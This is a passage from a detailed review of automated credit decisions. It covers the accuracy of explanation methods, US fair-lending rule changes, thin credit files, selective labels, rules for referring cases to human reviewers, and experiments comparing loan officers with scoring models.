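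Shanklin and colleagues show how the method can point an applicant to the wrong factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The method assigns the full 4 to whichever of the two interacting factors is switched second, then averages over both orders, so each gets 2. A notice that lists two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card balance alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the balance was a reporting error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

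One alternative is to rank factors by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed. This works in the example, but it fails when a model applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against relying on Shapley shares without further justification, but they do not propose a replacement.

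The leading reason for a refusal can also depend on which successful applicants the refused applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had just passed, then with the 50 just-passing applicants whose records the model treated as most similar. Changing the comparison group alone changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed the leading reason for about 7%.

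In one case, chosen because the change was so pronounced, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her card limit. The random comparison group also used 53% on average but had fewer overdue accounts, so late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so high card use was the leading reason.

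These percentages come from simulated data, and a notice that gives several reasons might name both factors. Regulators face a difficulty because both comparison groups had only narrowly passed. A lender could plausibly defend using either group by pointing to the CFPB's example, then choose the one that gave the more convenient reason.

Even the format of the data can change how important a factor appears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, and describes a 30-year-old whom a model rejects. Age appears highly important when the calculation uses her exact age, but can appear much less important when it uses the range "under 50". ECOA restricts the use of age in lending, so a lender would have a motive to prefer the range.

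### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB had said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made with complex models. A 2023 circular warned lenders that picking a reason from the regulation's sample checklist was sufficient only if the reason was specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

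The circulars explained an existing legal duty. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the statute and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons. A lender therefore cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is hard to explain, but lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's explicit statement that this excuse is not allowed.

The rules on discrimination changed more. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, effective 21 July, that reject disparate impact as a ground for liability under ECOA. The CFPB had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In August, the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

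Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

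Disparate impact matters in automated lending because a model that never receives an applicant's race or sex can still use data that correlate with them. Under the revised rule, unequal results without discriminatory intent no longer violate Regulation B. If New York repeated its Apple Card investigation today, the part that tested for disparate impact would have to rely on state law.

Even accurate reasons cannot show an applicant whether a factor hurts one group more than others. A notice might truthfully tell her that the lender marked her down for her university, but she would need data on thousands of other applicants to discover that this factor mostly hurts Black borrowers.

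### Earnest's underwriters

Massachusetts made an allegation of this kind against Earnest Operations, a student lender that agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement announced in July 2025. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also objected to a rule, in force until June 2023, that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card.

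The state relied on its own consumer protection law as well as ECOA. Other states may be able to do the same, but arguments based on disparate impact under ECOA are now harder to make.

Many of the allegations concerned Earnest's human underwriters. The company's written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could override the model on approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score indicated a higher rate. Earnest had no set way to record exceptions. According to the state, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

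Human discretion is an old problem in fair lending. The New York State Department of Financial Services reported that, when it examined other lenders, it found staff had too much discretion in evaluating applications. Automation may have preserved this problem at Earnest, because Massachusetts alleged that the company designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing applications.

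Earnest's employees also allegedly gave applicants wrong reasons. When they refused someone manually, they chose the reason from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked factors the models used, including school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, but sometimes it didn't give a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

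The settlement places controls on human review as well as on models. If Earnest uses underwriters' judgment, it must train the underwriters in fair-lending law, check their decisions every year, control their overrides and keep records for at least four years. It must also test its models for discrimination every year, adopt methods to ensure they are interpretable, and be able to validate each reason on every notice. This last duty goes further than the general rules, which require accurate reasons but do not specify how lenders should prove their accuracy.

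### Can an applicant rely on the reasons?

The argument for requiring reasons, as with the EU right to an explanation, is that applicants need to know what to contest. Reasons can also help people whose records are accurate. In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs began inviting some refused applicants to follow specific steps, such as reducing card debt, in return for approval. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000. These figures show that people will act on clear instructions, but because the bank had promised approval, they don't show that the reasons for the original refusals were right.

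The objection is that a plausible reason may not be the true cause. Wrong reasons are hard to spot because they are often true facts about the applicant. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the applicant did pay late and did make several credit inquiries, so nothing in the notice would look wrong to her. But if she needs to lower her risk score by 3.5 to qualify, clearing up the late payments would not be enough, because that would lower it by only 3. Correcting the misreported card balance would be enough.

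The lender could discover this by rerunning the application with one factor changed at a time, but she has no access to the model. If the lender lets her appeal, a reviewer who checks only the factors in the notice will find that both are accurate and uphold the refusal, while one who goes through the whole file with her might find the wrong balance.

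## Applicants with thin credit files: uncertainty and when to refer a case

A reviewer who goes through a whole file with an applicant can catch mistakes that don't show in a score. No lender can afford a reviewer for every application, so lenders need a rule for which cases to refer. The choice is hardest with thin files. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes a typical applicant with such a file, who has never had a credit card or a bank loan. Her pay arrives regularly, she pays her rent and utility bills on time, and she rarely overdraws her account, but little of this appears in a conventional credit file.

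Suppose a model estimates an applicant's probability of default at 9%, just under the lender's 10% cutoff. That estimate could mislead the lender for several reasons, and a human reviewer can help with only some of them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty is chance. The applicant may lose her job or fall ill next year, and no file shows that yet. If her true risk of default is 9%, neither a lender nor an underwriter could tell whether she would be one of the 9 in 100 who default, even if they knew everything about her today.

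The lender may also have too little data about her. The 9% may be an average over people with similarly thin files, some with a 4% risk and others with a 14% risk. Bank statements or a conversation about her job could show which kind of borrower she is, so this is the uncertainty that a review can reduce.

The lender may also lack data about people similar to the applicant. If it has usually refused such people, the model has few repayment outcomes from which to judge her. Gathering more facts about her helps less in this case, because there is little record of how people with those facts repaid.

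Finally, a model trained on loans made while jobs were plentiful may understate nearly everyone's risk in a recession. An underwriter looking at one file is unlikely to notice, but someone monitoring missed payments across thousands of loans might.

### How much noisier scores are for thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less informative a credit score is for people with little credit history. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised US consumers from 2009 to 2017 with property deeds, a marketing database and information on mortgage lenders. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. They used other debts because rejected applicants had no mortgage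 to default on.

The study's main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

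Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model would close the gap in accuracy between groups. They trained three kinds of model on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from each credit file. Building separate models for each group made little difference, and neither did giving the smaller groups more weight in another test. Differences in what the files contained, such as their length, past defaults and mix of loans, accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. Most of the rest concerned people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce this remaining gap, and the researchers suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable.

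A noisy score can cost a good applicant the loan because a sensible lender gives a weak signal less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines what it learns about the applicant with the average for her group. With a single signal, the formula is:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *h*/(*h* + *h*₀)

Here *h* is the precision of the signal (the inverse of its error variance), and *h*₀ is the inverse of the variance of true risk within the group. Suppose the group average is 620 points, the lender approves at 660, and the applicant's record alone indicates 700. If *h* is four times *h*₀, then *w* is 0.8, her estimated score is 684, and she gets the loan. If *h* is half of *h*₀, then *w* is one third, her estimated score is about 647, and the lender refuses her. A noisy signal can also help a risky applicant if her group's average is above the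 cutoff.

The researchers fitted their model to the US mortgage market to simulate the effect of more precise credit scores. They needed to know the default risk of people whom lenders had only just approved. Banks lend somewhat more freely shortly before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages them to serve poorer neighbourhoods, so the researchers used the timing of these examinations to estimate that risk. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as other applicants' raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the gain came from fewer refusals of people whose true risk met the lender's standard. Approvals of low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also exposed risky borrowers.

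These simulated gains depend on strong assumptions, including that lenders compete until they make no profit and that errors in scores follow a bell curve. The researchers also had to infer minority status from names and addresses. The finding that scores are less accurate for thin files doesn't depend on the simulation.

In another simulation, Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from the lender's decision, and the gap between groups in mistaken refusals grew. The information they removed included debt relative to income and what loan officers learned from dealing with applicants. Software can now collect some of this information. With an applicant's consent, a model can summarise a year of bank transactions as average income, how much income varies, and the money left each month after essential spending. According to International Banker, the Bank for International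 Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in 2024 that such data can significantly improve default prediction for underserved groups. But the lender still needs to know how earlier borrowers with similar accounts repaid.

### Outcomes that lenders never see

Lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Insurers have a similar problem with fraud, because they investigate suspicious claims but seldom find out whether a claim they paid immediately was genuine.

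In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure the effect because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way. A lender that tested its model only on its usual borrowers would therefore think the model much better than it was. In the experiment, the AUC from such tests typically differed from the model's true AUC by about 0.12.

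Many lenders use reject inference, which assigns probable outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the training data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. At Monedo, this cut the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, labelled only the refused applicants about whom a simple model was most confident, and raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential". *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some in the field attribute any benefit to pure chance.

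In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) explains why the correction is so difficult. One standard method needs a fact that predicts repayment but did not influence whether the lender approved the loan. Lenders use any such fact they can find in their approval decisions, which disqualifies it. Bücker reanalysed a published study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Neither the bank's data nor a second, much larger dataset contained a usable fact of this kind.

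Collecting more records in the same way does not solve the problem. LendingClub, a US online lender, rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applications it received in 2012. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that even unlimited data of this kind can leave a model's largest errors unknown. The proposed remedy is to state how much refused applicants might differ from approved ones. Suppose 10% of approved applicants with a certain record default, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the odds for refused applicants with the same record could be between half and twice that, their default rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%. A lender with a 10% cutoff can't tell from this range whether it was right to refuse them. The factor of two is itself an assumption that the lender's own records cannot confirm.

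A lender can narrow the range by finding out what happened to some of the applicants it refused, and how much it narrows depends on which ones the lender chooses. In experiments that concealed known repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Choosing the most informative cases removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors, while choosing at random removed 16%. A lender that buys credit bureau data on people it refused could use this method to decide whom to look up.

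Running refused applicants through the existing model does not show whether it judges them correctly. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring from bank statements in Malaysia, ran this check and found that no refused applicant scored as low-risk. It took the result as support for extending the model to people with little credit history. But the model had learned only from approved applicants. If it misjudges the kind of people the lender refuses, it will misjudge them in this check too.

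Human decisions can make it harder to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. If an underwriter refuses someone because of an unrecorded phone call, approved and refused applicants with identical files are no longer comparable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as an added difficulty in comparing an algorithm with people who knew more than the records show. Lenders that refer cases therefore have a reason to record what the reviewer learned as well as the decision.

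### Equally accurate models that disagree

Analysts can use the same records to build many models with almost the same overall accuracy, for instance by choosing different variables or a different random starting point. Some of these models would approve our applicant and others would deny her. This is called model multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) raises the concern that someone refused by one model has grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would approve them.

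Two equally accurate models may disagree about many borrowers or none. Suppose each misjudges 100 of 1,000 past borrowers. They agree about everyone if they misjudge the same 100 people, but disagree about 200 if they misjudge different people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this point about models that predict reoffending, and finds that multiplicity (disagreement between equally accurate models) may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

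A lender can measure the disagreement for each applicant by training, say, 20 good models and comparing their predictions. If they all put her risk between 8% and 10%, the choice of model makes little difference. If they range from 4% to 15%, an estimate of 9% depends heavily on which model the analysts arbitrarily chose. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that such disagreement may mark a fundamentally difficult case, so it is a plausible trigger for referral.

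Disagreement between models is still an imperfect sign that a case should be referred. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Twenty models that learned from the same approved borrowers can agree and all be wrong about someone the lender would normally refuse. When models do disagree, a reviewer may have no way of learning more about the applicant.

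### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a lender earns $600 if a loan is repaid and loses $5,400 if the borrower defaults. With a probability of default *p*, approval is worth on average:

600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p* = 600 − 6,000*p*

Denial is worth nothing to the lender, so it should approve when *p* is below 10%.

Two applicants both have an estimated default risk of 9%. One has a thin file, and a $40 review would show that her risk is either 4% or 14%, each equally likely. The other has a long record, and the same review would show a risk of 8% or 10%. Approving either applicant without a review is worth $60.

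| Applicant | What a review would show | Approve without review | Review, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file | 4% or 14% | $60 | $140 |
| Long record | 8% or 10% | $60 | $20 |

If the review puts the thin-file applicant's risk of default at 4%, the lender approves the loan and expects to earn $360. If it puts the risk at 14%, a loan would lose $240 on average, so the lender refuses and earns nothing. These two outcomes average $180, or $140 after paying for the review. For the other applicant, the lender expects to earn $120 if the risk is 8% and to break even if it is 10%. That averages $60, the same as without a review, so paying for the review leaves the lender $40 worse off.

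Referring a case is worthwhile when a person can obtain information that would change the decision, and when that change is worth more than the cost of the review. A score close to the cutoff isn't enough. A lender that refers everyone in a middle band of scores treats applicants with thin and long files alike. To distinguish between them, the lender has to know how much a review is likely to reveal. It can estimate this from past referrals by comparing how much reviews changed the estimated risk for thin and long files.

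The same calculation applies on the other side of the cutoff. If a thin-file applicant scores 16% and her true risk is either 6% or 26%, the software would deny her and the lender would earn nothing. A review would find her creditworthy half the time, and in those cases the lender would expect to earn $240. On average, the review is worth $80 after its cost.

If a $5 feed of bank transactions would reveal as much as the $40 human review, the lender should buy the feed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that screens payments for fraud, which should buy a customer's transaction history or a report on her device only if the gain in accuracy covers the fee. A reviewer is worth paying when someone has to ask questions, for example about a job that starts next month or a debt that the applicant says belongs to someone else.

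So far the sum has counted only the lender's money. Suppose a wrong denial costs the applicant $300, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Denial then has an average cost of 300(1 − *p*), and approval is better when:

600 − 6,000*p* > −300(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is below about 14.3%. The thin-file applicant at 9% should now get the loan whether her true risk is 4% or 14%, so reviewing her wastes $40. For the applicant at 16%, the review becomes much more valuable. Denying her without a review costs her an average of $252. With a review, half the time the lender approves her at 6% and gains $240, and half the time it denies her at 26%, which costs her an average of $222. After paying for the review, the average result is a loss of $31. The review therefore improves the result by $221, compared with $80 when only the lender's money counted.

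Counting the applicant's loss therefore means that reviewers spend more of their time on people the software would deny. Lenders that count only their own money will tend to refer too few of these people. But default can hurt the borrower too. If it costs her $2,000 in fees and damaged credit, the cutoff falls back to about 10.8%, and reviewing the thin-file applicant at 9% is worthwhile again. So the case for automatic approval depends on how much a loan harms someone who can't repay it.

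A lender can also approve some loans at an expected loss to learn about future applicants. In this example, approving someone at 12% loses $120 on average, so 500 such loans would cost about $60,000 and supply 500 outcomes the lender would not otherwise see. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) tests this kind of exploration on synthetic data. One version approves a random share of the applicants between clear acceptance and clear rejection. Another limits exploration to applicants whose confidence interval, the range of plausible risks, includes the cutoff.

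### Methods for choosing which cases to refer

Computer scientists have written formal rules for when to refer a case. The oldest is Chow's reject rule, which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces to a 1970 paper. "Reject" here means that the software makes no decision. The rule compares the expected cost of the software's best decision with a fixed cost of referral, and refers the case if the referral cost is lower. If the software's probabilities and the referral cost are accurate, no other rule based on those probabilities has a lower average cost.

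A fixed referral cost is a poor description of lending. Using the figures above and counting no loss to the applicant, approving someone has an expected cost of 5,400*p*, and denying them has an expected cost of 600(1 − *p*). If a referral costs $40 and always produces the right answer, Chow's rule refers everyone with a risk between about 0.7% and 93%, which is nearly everybody. The range is this wide because we assumed the reviewer is always right, which would require knowing who will lose their job next year. The rule also treats our two applicants at 9% alike, since it depends only on the probability. If selective labels or a recession make the probabilities wrong, the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

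Learning to defer does not assume that every referral is equally useful. Analysts train the system on cases with both a human expert's decision and the true outcome, and it learns which kinds of case the expert handles better than the software. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that finding the best rule directly takes too much computation, so developers minimise a substitute measure of error that is easier to work with. The stronger methods are proven to be consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute also leads to the best division of work between software and expert.

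That proof concerns average costs in the long run, and it assumes that new applicants and reviewers resemble those in the training data. Lenders also lack much of the data the method needs, including outcomes for people they refused and human opinions on cases the software decided alone. Researchers often simulate the experts instead. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025), for example, uses synthetic experts and lists the absence of real human judgments among its limitations. Such tests can show that the mathematics works, but not whether underwriters assess thin files better than the model does.

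Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not require the model's probabilities to be right. Instead of a single prediction, it produces a set of outcomes that remain plausible. Analysts set aside a group of past borrowers with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and choose an error rate α, such as 10%. For each borrower they calculate a score:

*S* = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to what actually happened)

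A high score means that the model gave the outcome a low probability. An outcome stays in a new applicant's set unless its score is higher than those of about 90% of the calibration cases.

In the basic version, the right answer is in the set at least 90% of the time across all applicants. When defaults are rare, it can meet that target while missing most of them. The class-conditional version calibrates separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid, and so promises at least 90% for each:

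P(true outcome in set | outcome = *y*) ≥ 1 − α, for each outcome *y*

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 defaulters and 999 people who repaid. Analysts rank the defaulters from highest to lowest predicted risk and take the 90th, whose predicted risk is, say, 7%. An applicant's prediction set includes "default" if their predicted risk is 7% or more. Analysts then rank the people who repaid from lowest to highest predicted risk and take the 900th, whose predicted risk is, say, 20%. The applicant's prediction set includes "repay" if their predicted risk is 20% or less. The lender can approve applicants below 7%, deny those above 20% and refer the rest, whose prediction sets contain both outcomes.

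The guarantee is that, on average, at most 10% of the people who would default get automatic approval and at most 10% of those who would repay get automatic denial. More than 10% of automatic approvals could still end in default. The limits also may not hold for applicants with thin files as a group. If one defaulter in five has a thin file, the software could automatically approve 30% of defaulters with thin files and 5% of other defaulters and still meet the overall limit.

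The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning new applicants must come from the same population as the calibration cases. A lender's calibration cases are people it approved, but its new applicants include the kind it used to refuse. *PixSim* (2026), a payment fraud simulator, deals with the same difficulty: once a bank blocks a payment, nobody observes whether it was fraudulent. Economic changes also break exchangeability. Adaptive versions adjust the thresholds as new outcomes arrive, but borrowers may take a year or more to default, so the corrections come late.

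### A test on credit data

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested these methods on 15 public datasets, including one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, of whom 22.1% defaulted. With a target of 90%, the basic conformal method included "default" in its prediction set for only 57.7% of the customers who defaulted. Class-conditional calibration raised this to 90.3%.

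The researchers then assigned a cost of 10 units to a wrong approval, 1 to a wrong denial and 0.5 to a review. On the Taiwanese data, a version that used these costs and referred ambiguous cases had 13.6% lower expected losses than a single cutoff chosen to minimise cost. That saving is useful but much smaller than the 38.6% the researchers report across all the datasets, which include truck failures and medical scans.

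Both results depend on referring many cases. Across the 15 datasets, class-conditional prediction referred an average of 38.3% of cases and the cost-controlled version 71.9%. The study lists an average cost of 0.021 per case for the cost-controlled version, but this can't include the reviewers' time, because reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 units each would cost about 0.36 per case. The main calculations also assume that reviewers are always right.

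A further limitation for thin files is that everyone in the Taiwanese data already had a credit card. The researchers drew both the calibration and the test cases from these customers, so the test shows that the method works when exchangeability holds. It provides no evidence about applicants the card issuer turned down.

### How many cases reviewers can take

A lender that refers too many cases creates a queue. Singh and colleagues give the condition for keeping it under control:

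λ*r*/(*k*μ) < 1

λ is the number of applications that arrive each day, *r* the share the software refers, *k* the number of reviewers, and μ the number of cases each reviewer can finish in a day. If 1,000 applications arrive each day and each reviewer finishes 20 cases a day, the backlog will grow without limit unless there are at least 20 reviewers at a referral rate of 38.3%, or at least 36 at a rate of 71.9%.

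Waiting times rise steeply even before that point. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average wait is the length of four reviews when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 reviews at 95%. The cost of a referral therefore depends on the state of the queue, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) emphasises. In the example where only the lender's money counts, reviewing the thin-file applicant at 9% gains the lender $120 before it pays the reviewer $40, so referring her stops being worthwhile once the delay to her and everyone behind her costs more than $80.

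Singh and colleagues propose that lenders with too few reviewers raise α, the permitted error rate, until their staff can handle the number of referrals. If a lender raises it from 10% to 20%, the software can wrongly approve up to a fifth of the people who would default and wrongly deny up to a fifth of those who would repay. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how many reviewers the lender employs. Alternatively, the lender could refer only the cases where it expects a review to help most, which would put many thin files ahead of long records with the same score.

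Singh and colleagues also warn that a heavy load tires reviewers and leads to more mistakes, although their cost model assumes a constant rate of human error. Under their standard assumptions, referral saved money only while reviewers got fewer than 18% of the referred cases wrong.

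## Experiments with loan officers: does human review improve decisions?

Referring a case to a person improves decisions only if that person corrects more of the software's mistakes than they add. Reviewers are prone to automation bias and to its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a sound recommendation because they trust their own judgment more. Researchers have tested reviewers in online experiments and inside lending companies. The results depended heavily on whether the reviewer had information that the software lacked.

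### Fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could send back any amount, and repaid 108 on average. For the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes.

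The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do best. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair model was less accurate, at 84.5% against 91.7% in the lending task. The researchers did not test either model on separate data, so both figures may be too high.

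In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but they followed the advice only loosely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People with AI advice therefore earned no more than people without it. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

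Although participants followed the AI's advice only weakly, it still changed which applicants they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences for one sex or nationality influenced their choices about as much with either model as without AI.

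Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This aversion does little to protect applicants, because reviewers can disregard most of the software's recommendations and still reproduce its discrimination.

In other settings, people copy biased advice more directly. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason of their own to prefer one, which may explain why they followed the advice.

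The Joint Research Centre's task was very different from lending at a bank. The loans were worth a few euros, and participants saw the same traits the generic model used and could not question applicants. The experiment is good evidence of how people use advice when they have no information beyond what the software uses, but it could not test whether a loan officer's own knowledge would have helped.

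### Underwriters against a machine

Starting in 2013, a large US car lender randomly assigned each loan application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or an automated system. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

Those are relative differences. In an earlier presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues put profit at 26.4% of the amount invested for human-underwritten loans and 2.7 percentage points higher for machine-underwritten loans. The default rate on the machine-underwritten loans was 1.6 points lower. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and made about 140,000 loans. Many borrowers were still repaying, so the researchers estimated the final profit on their loans. Among loans old enough to have reached the end of their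 term, the machine's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

Some of the extra profit probably came out of borrowers' pockets, because the machine charged interest rates 0.44 points higher on average.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Their performance differed on riskier and more complex loans ("complex" meant that default was hard to predict). According to the online appendix to the study by Jansen and colleagues, underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine put the risk factors into an equation.

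Incentives made the underwriters' results worse. The lender had to outbid competitors for each loan, and it charged higher rates to high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the auction could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate by keeping the loan just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

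The experiment compared people with a machine, so it did not test what happens when a person reviews the machine's recommendation. Its figures also can't show whether people or the machine wrongly refused more applicants.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested a combination of human and machine judgment. The lenders were 428 companies that supplied goods to other businesses on credit. All used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers also had a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it if they had private information about the customer.

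The suppliers with the slider increased their deviations from the recommended limits by 18% more than suppliers without it. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, they achieved a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults than the suppliers without the slider.

The benefit came mainly from privately held customers with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. A supplier may visit a customer's premises, talk to its staff and know what it plans to order, and little of this information reaches a database if the firm is obscure. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most.

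Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, giving suppliers discretion led to worse payment. But suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales.

Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform. Some suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less rather than with none.

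### Why people helped in one study and not the other

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The car loans seem to contradict this, since people did worst on the cases that were hardest to predict. But a case can be hard because the file contains many facts that are hard to weigh together, or because it contains too few. An equation weighs recorded facts more consistently than a person with a table of tiers. The suppliers did best with customers the model had little information about, and they could add some of their own.

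This matters for thin files, which a lender might refer to a human reviewer simply because the model is unsure. A reviewer who has only the same short file is in the same position as the car underwriters, or a worse one, while a reviewer who can phone the applicant's employer is closer to the position of the suppliers.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

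The two groups of lenders also had different kinds of freedom. The suppliers' slider started at the model's recommendation and moved within set bounds. Their total credit hardly changed, so giving one customer more meant giving another less. The car underwriters started from the lender's guidelines instead of a machine's recommendation, and could win business by underpricing risk. Still, both groups took on more risk when they were competing for a customer.

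### Loan officers with the final say

A small-business lender in China let its AI model decide on loans alone from 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. A new cap on interest rates had limited the model's ability to charge risky borrowers more, and the company wanted customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data. The model now recommends a decision, an amount, a rate and a term, and the company assigns the case to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then decides and records the reasons.

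*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what those loans would have earned on the model's terms. The officers added profit on average, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

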